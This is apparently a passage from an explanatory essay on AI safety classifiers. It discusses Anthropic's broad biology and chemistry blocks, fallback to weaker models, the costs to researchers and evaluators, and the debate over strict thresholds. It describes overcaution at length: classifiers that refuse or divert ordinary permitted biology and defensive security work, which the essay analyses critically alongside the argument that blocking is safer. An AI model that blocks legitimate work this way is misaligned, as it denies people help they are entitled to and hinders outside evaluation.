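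None of these studies varied unfamiliarity and resemblance to harm separately. An experiment that did would need both harmless requests on topics that are new to the model and unlike any known harm, and equally new requests that resemble a known harm. Until someone runs it, resemblance is the better-supported explanation.

If that explanation is right, these safeguards refuse harmless requests that they can't tell from harmful ones, as the maze filters did with merged states, but don't treat a request as a threat just because it is unfamiliar. They may therefore let through a new kind of harm that resembles nothing in their rules or training examples.

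Anthropic responded to one kind of uncertainty by blocking more requests. Its classifiers had long blocked a narrow set related to biological weapons. The company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was no longer certain this was enough, because its models had become more useful for real scientific work. It therefore extended the block to most of biology and chemistry. This resembles adding unfamiliar states to the failure set, except that the designers chose the region by subject rather than by measuring what their model had failed to learn.

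### Passing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed and is available only to selected organisations. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Opus 4.8 also handled flagged attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model.

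This fallback is milder than a refusal, but it makes users safer only to the extent that the weaker model is less dangerous. The Opus 5 system card reports a cybersecurity test of 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, with safeguards off. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of cases, Opus 5 in 52% and Opus 4.8 in 9%. On this test, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 removes about nine-tenths of the successes, while replacing it with Opus 5 removes only about four-tenths. In the cost inequality, a more capable fallback model lowers C, the loss to legitimate users, but raises q, the chance of harm after intervening.

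Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the newer Opus 5.5 hands risky biology requests to Opus 5 and risky security requests to Opus 4.8. When a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, no other model answers instead. Each classifier still makes a yes-or-no decision, so the response to a flagged request depends on its category and not on how dangerous that particular request appears.

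The classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's messages, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch to the weaker model. The conversation then stays with that model until the user changes it back, and the flagged request may trigger another switch if it is still in the conversation. Companies that build their own software on the models get no automatic fallback unless they configure one. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including biology requests, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

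### Costs in biology and security

A broad classifier can block much of ordinary biology. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, calls Fable 5's safeguards "deliberately conservative" and lists laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms among the blocked subjects.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

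Opus 5 helps users search source code for weaknesses but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which people can't easily read. Anthropic drew this line because programmers routinely search their own source code, whereas searching compiled programs is more often a technique of attackers. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly less defensive work than Fable 5's and still caught nearly as many harmful requests. Anthropic accepts that some people with legitimate reasons to examine compiled programs will lose the model's help.

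Strict safeguards also make models harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators withheld confidential prompts because Anthropic required users to let it keep their data for 30 days.

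### The dispute over strict thresholds

Anthropic argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a false alarm only sends the user to a weaker model. It adds that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that the two can be hard to tell apart even without disguise. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's classifier therefore also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

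The argument for blocking every request within the margin weakens as catastrophic requests become rarer. Suppose that one request in a million within the margin would lead to a catastrophe if the stronger model answered it, and that the weaker model's answer would prevent this. Blocking the whole margin is then worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than a million times as bad as a needless fallback. Most people would probably agree that an attack that could kill thousands of people is that bad. If the figure is one request in a trillion, the catastrophe has to be more than a trillion times as bad, and the answer is much less obvious. Nobody has the records needed to choose between these figures, and base rates suggest that nearly all of the blocked requests are harmless in either case.

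One reply is that the argument underestimates C. A student who gets a slightly worse explanation loses little, but a fallback that slows the development of a drug may harm patients. Anthropic itself regards biology and medicine as the field where AI can do the most good, so the same capability that makes misuse dangerous also makes blocking legitimate work harmful. Röttger and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a model that refuses everything would be harmless but useless.

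Anthropic replies that the alternative at launch was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Compared with no release, releasing the model with the broad classifier left biologists no worse off and gave people in other fields a better model. That is a good defence of a temporary measure, but it became weaker once a narrower classifier was possible. By Anthropic's own figures, most of the original fallbacks were avoidable two months later.

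A harder objection to answer is that outsiders have to take these figures on trust. Anthropic decides which requests count as harmful, and it measured the 85% reduction and the coverage of its security classifiers itself. The classifiers also divert requests from the evaluators who could check whether the thresholds are reasonable.

Verified access avoids part of the dispute by considering who is asking as well as what they ask. A question about growing a virus is less worrying from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account, so a developer can allow the laboratory more without changing its threshold for expected harm. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and the life sciences, although the security programme does not currently include Opus 5.5. These programmes help organisations that can prove who they are, but an independent researcher or a student without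 an institution may still get the weaker model.
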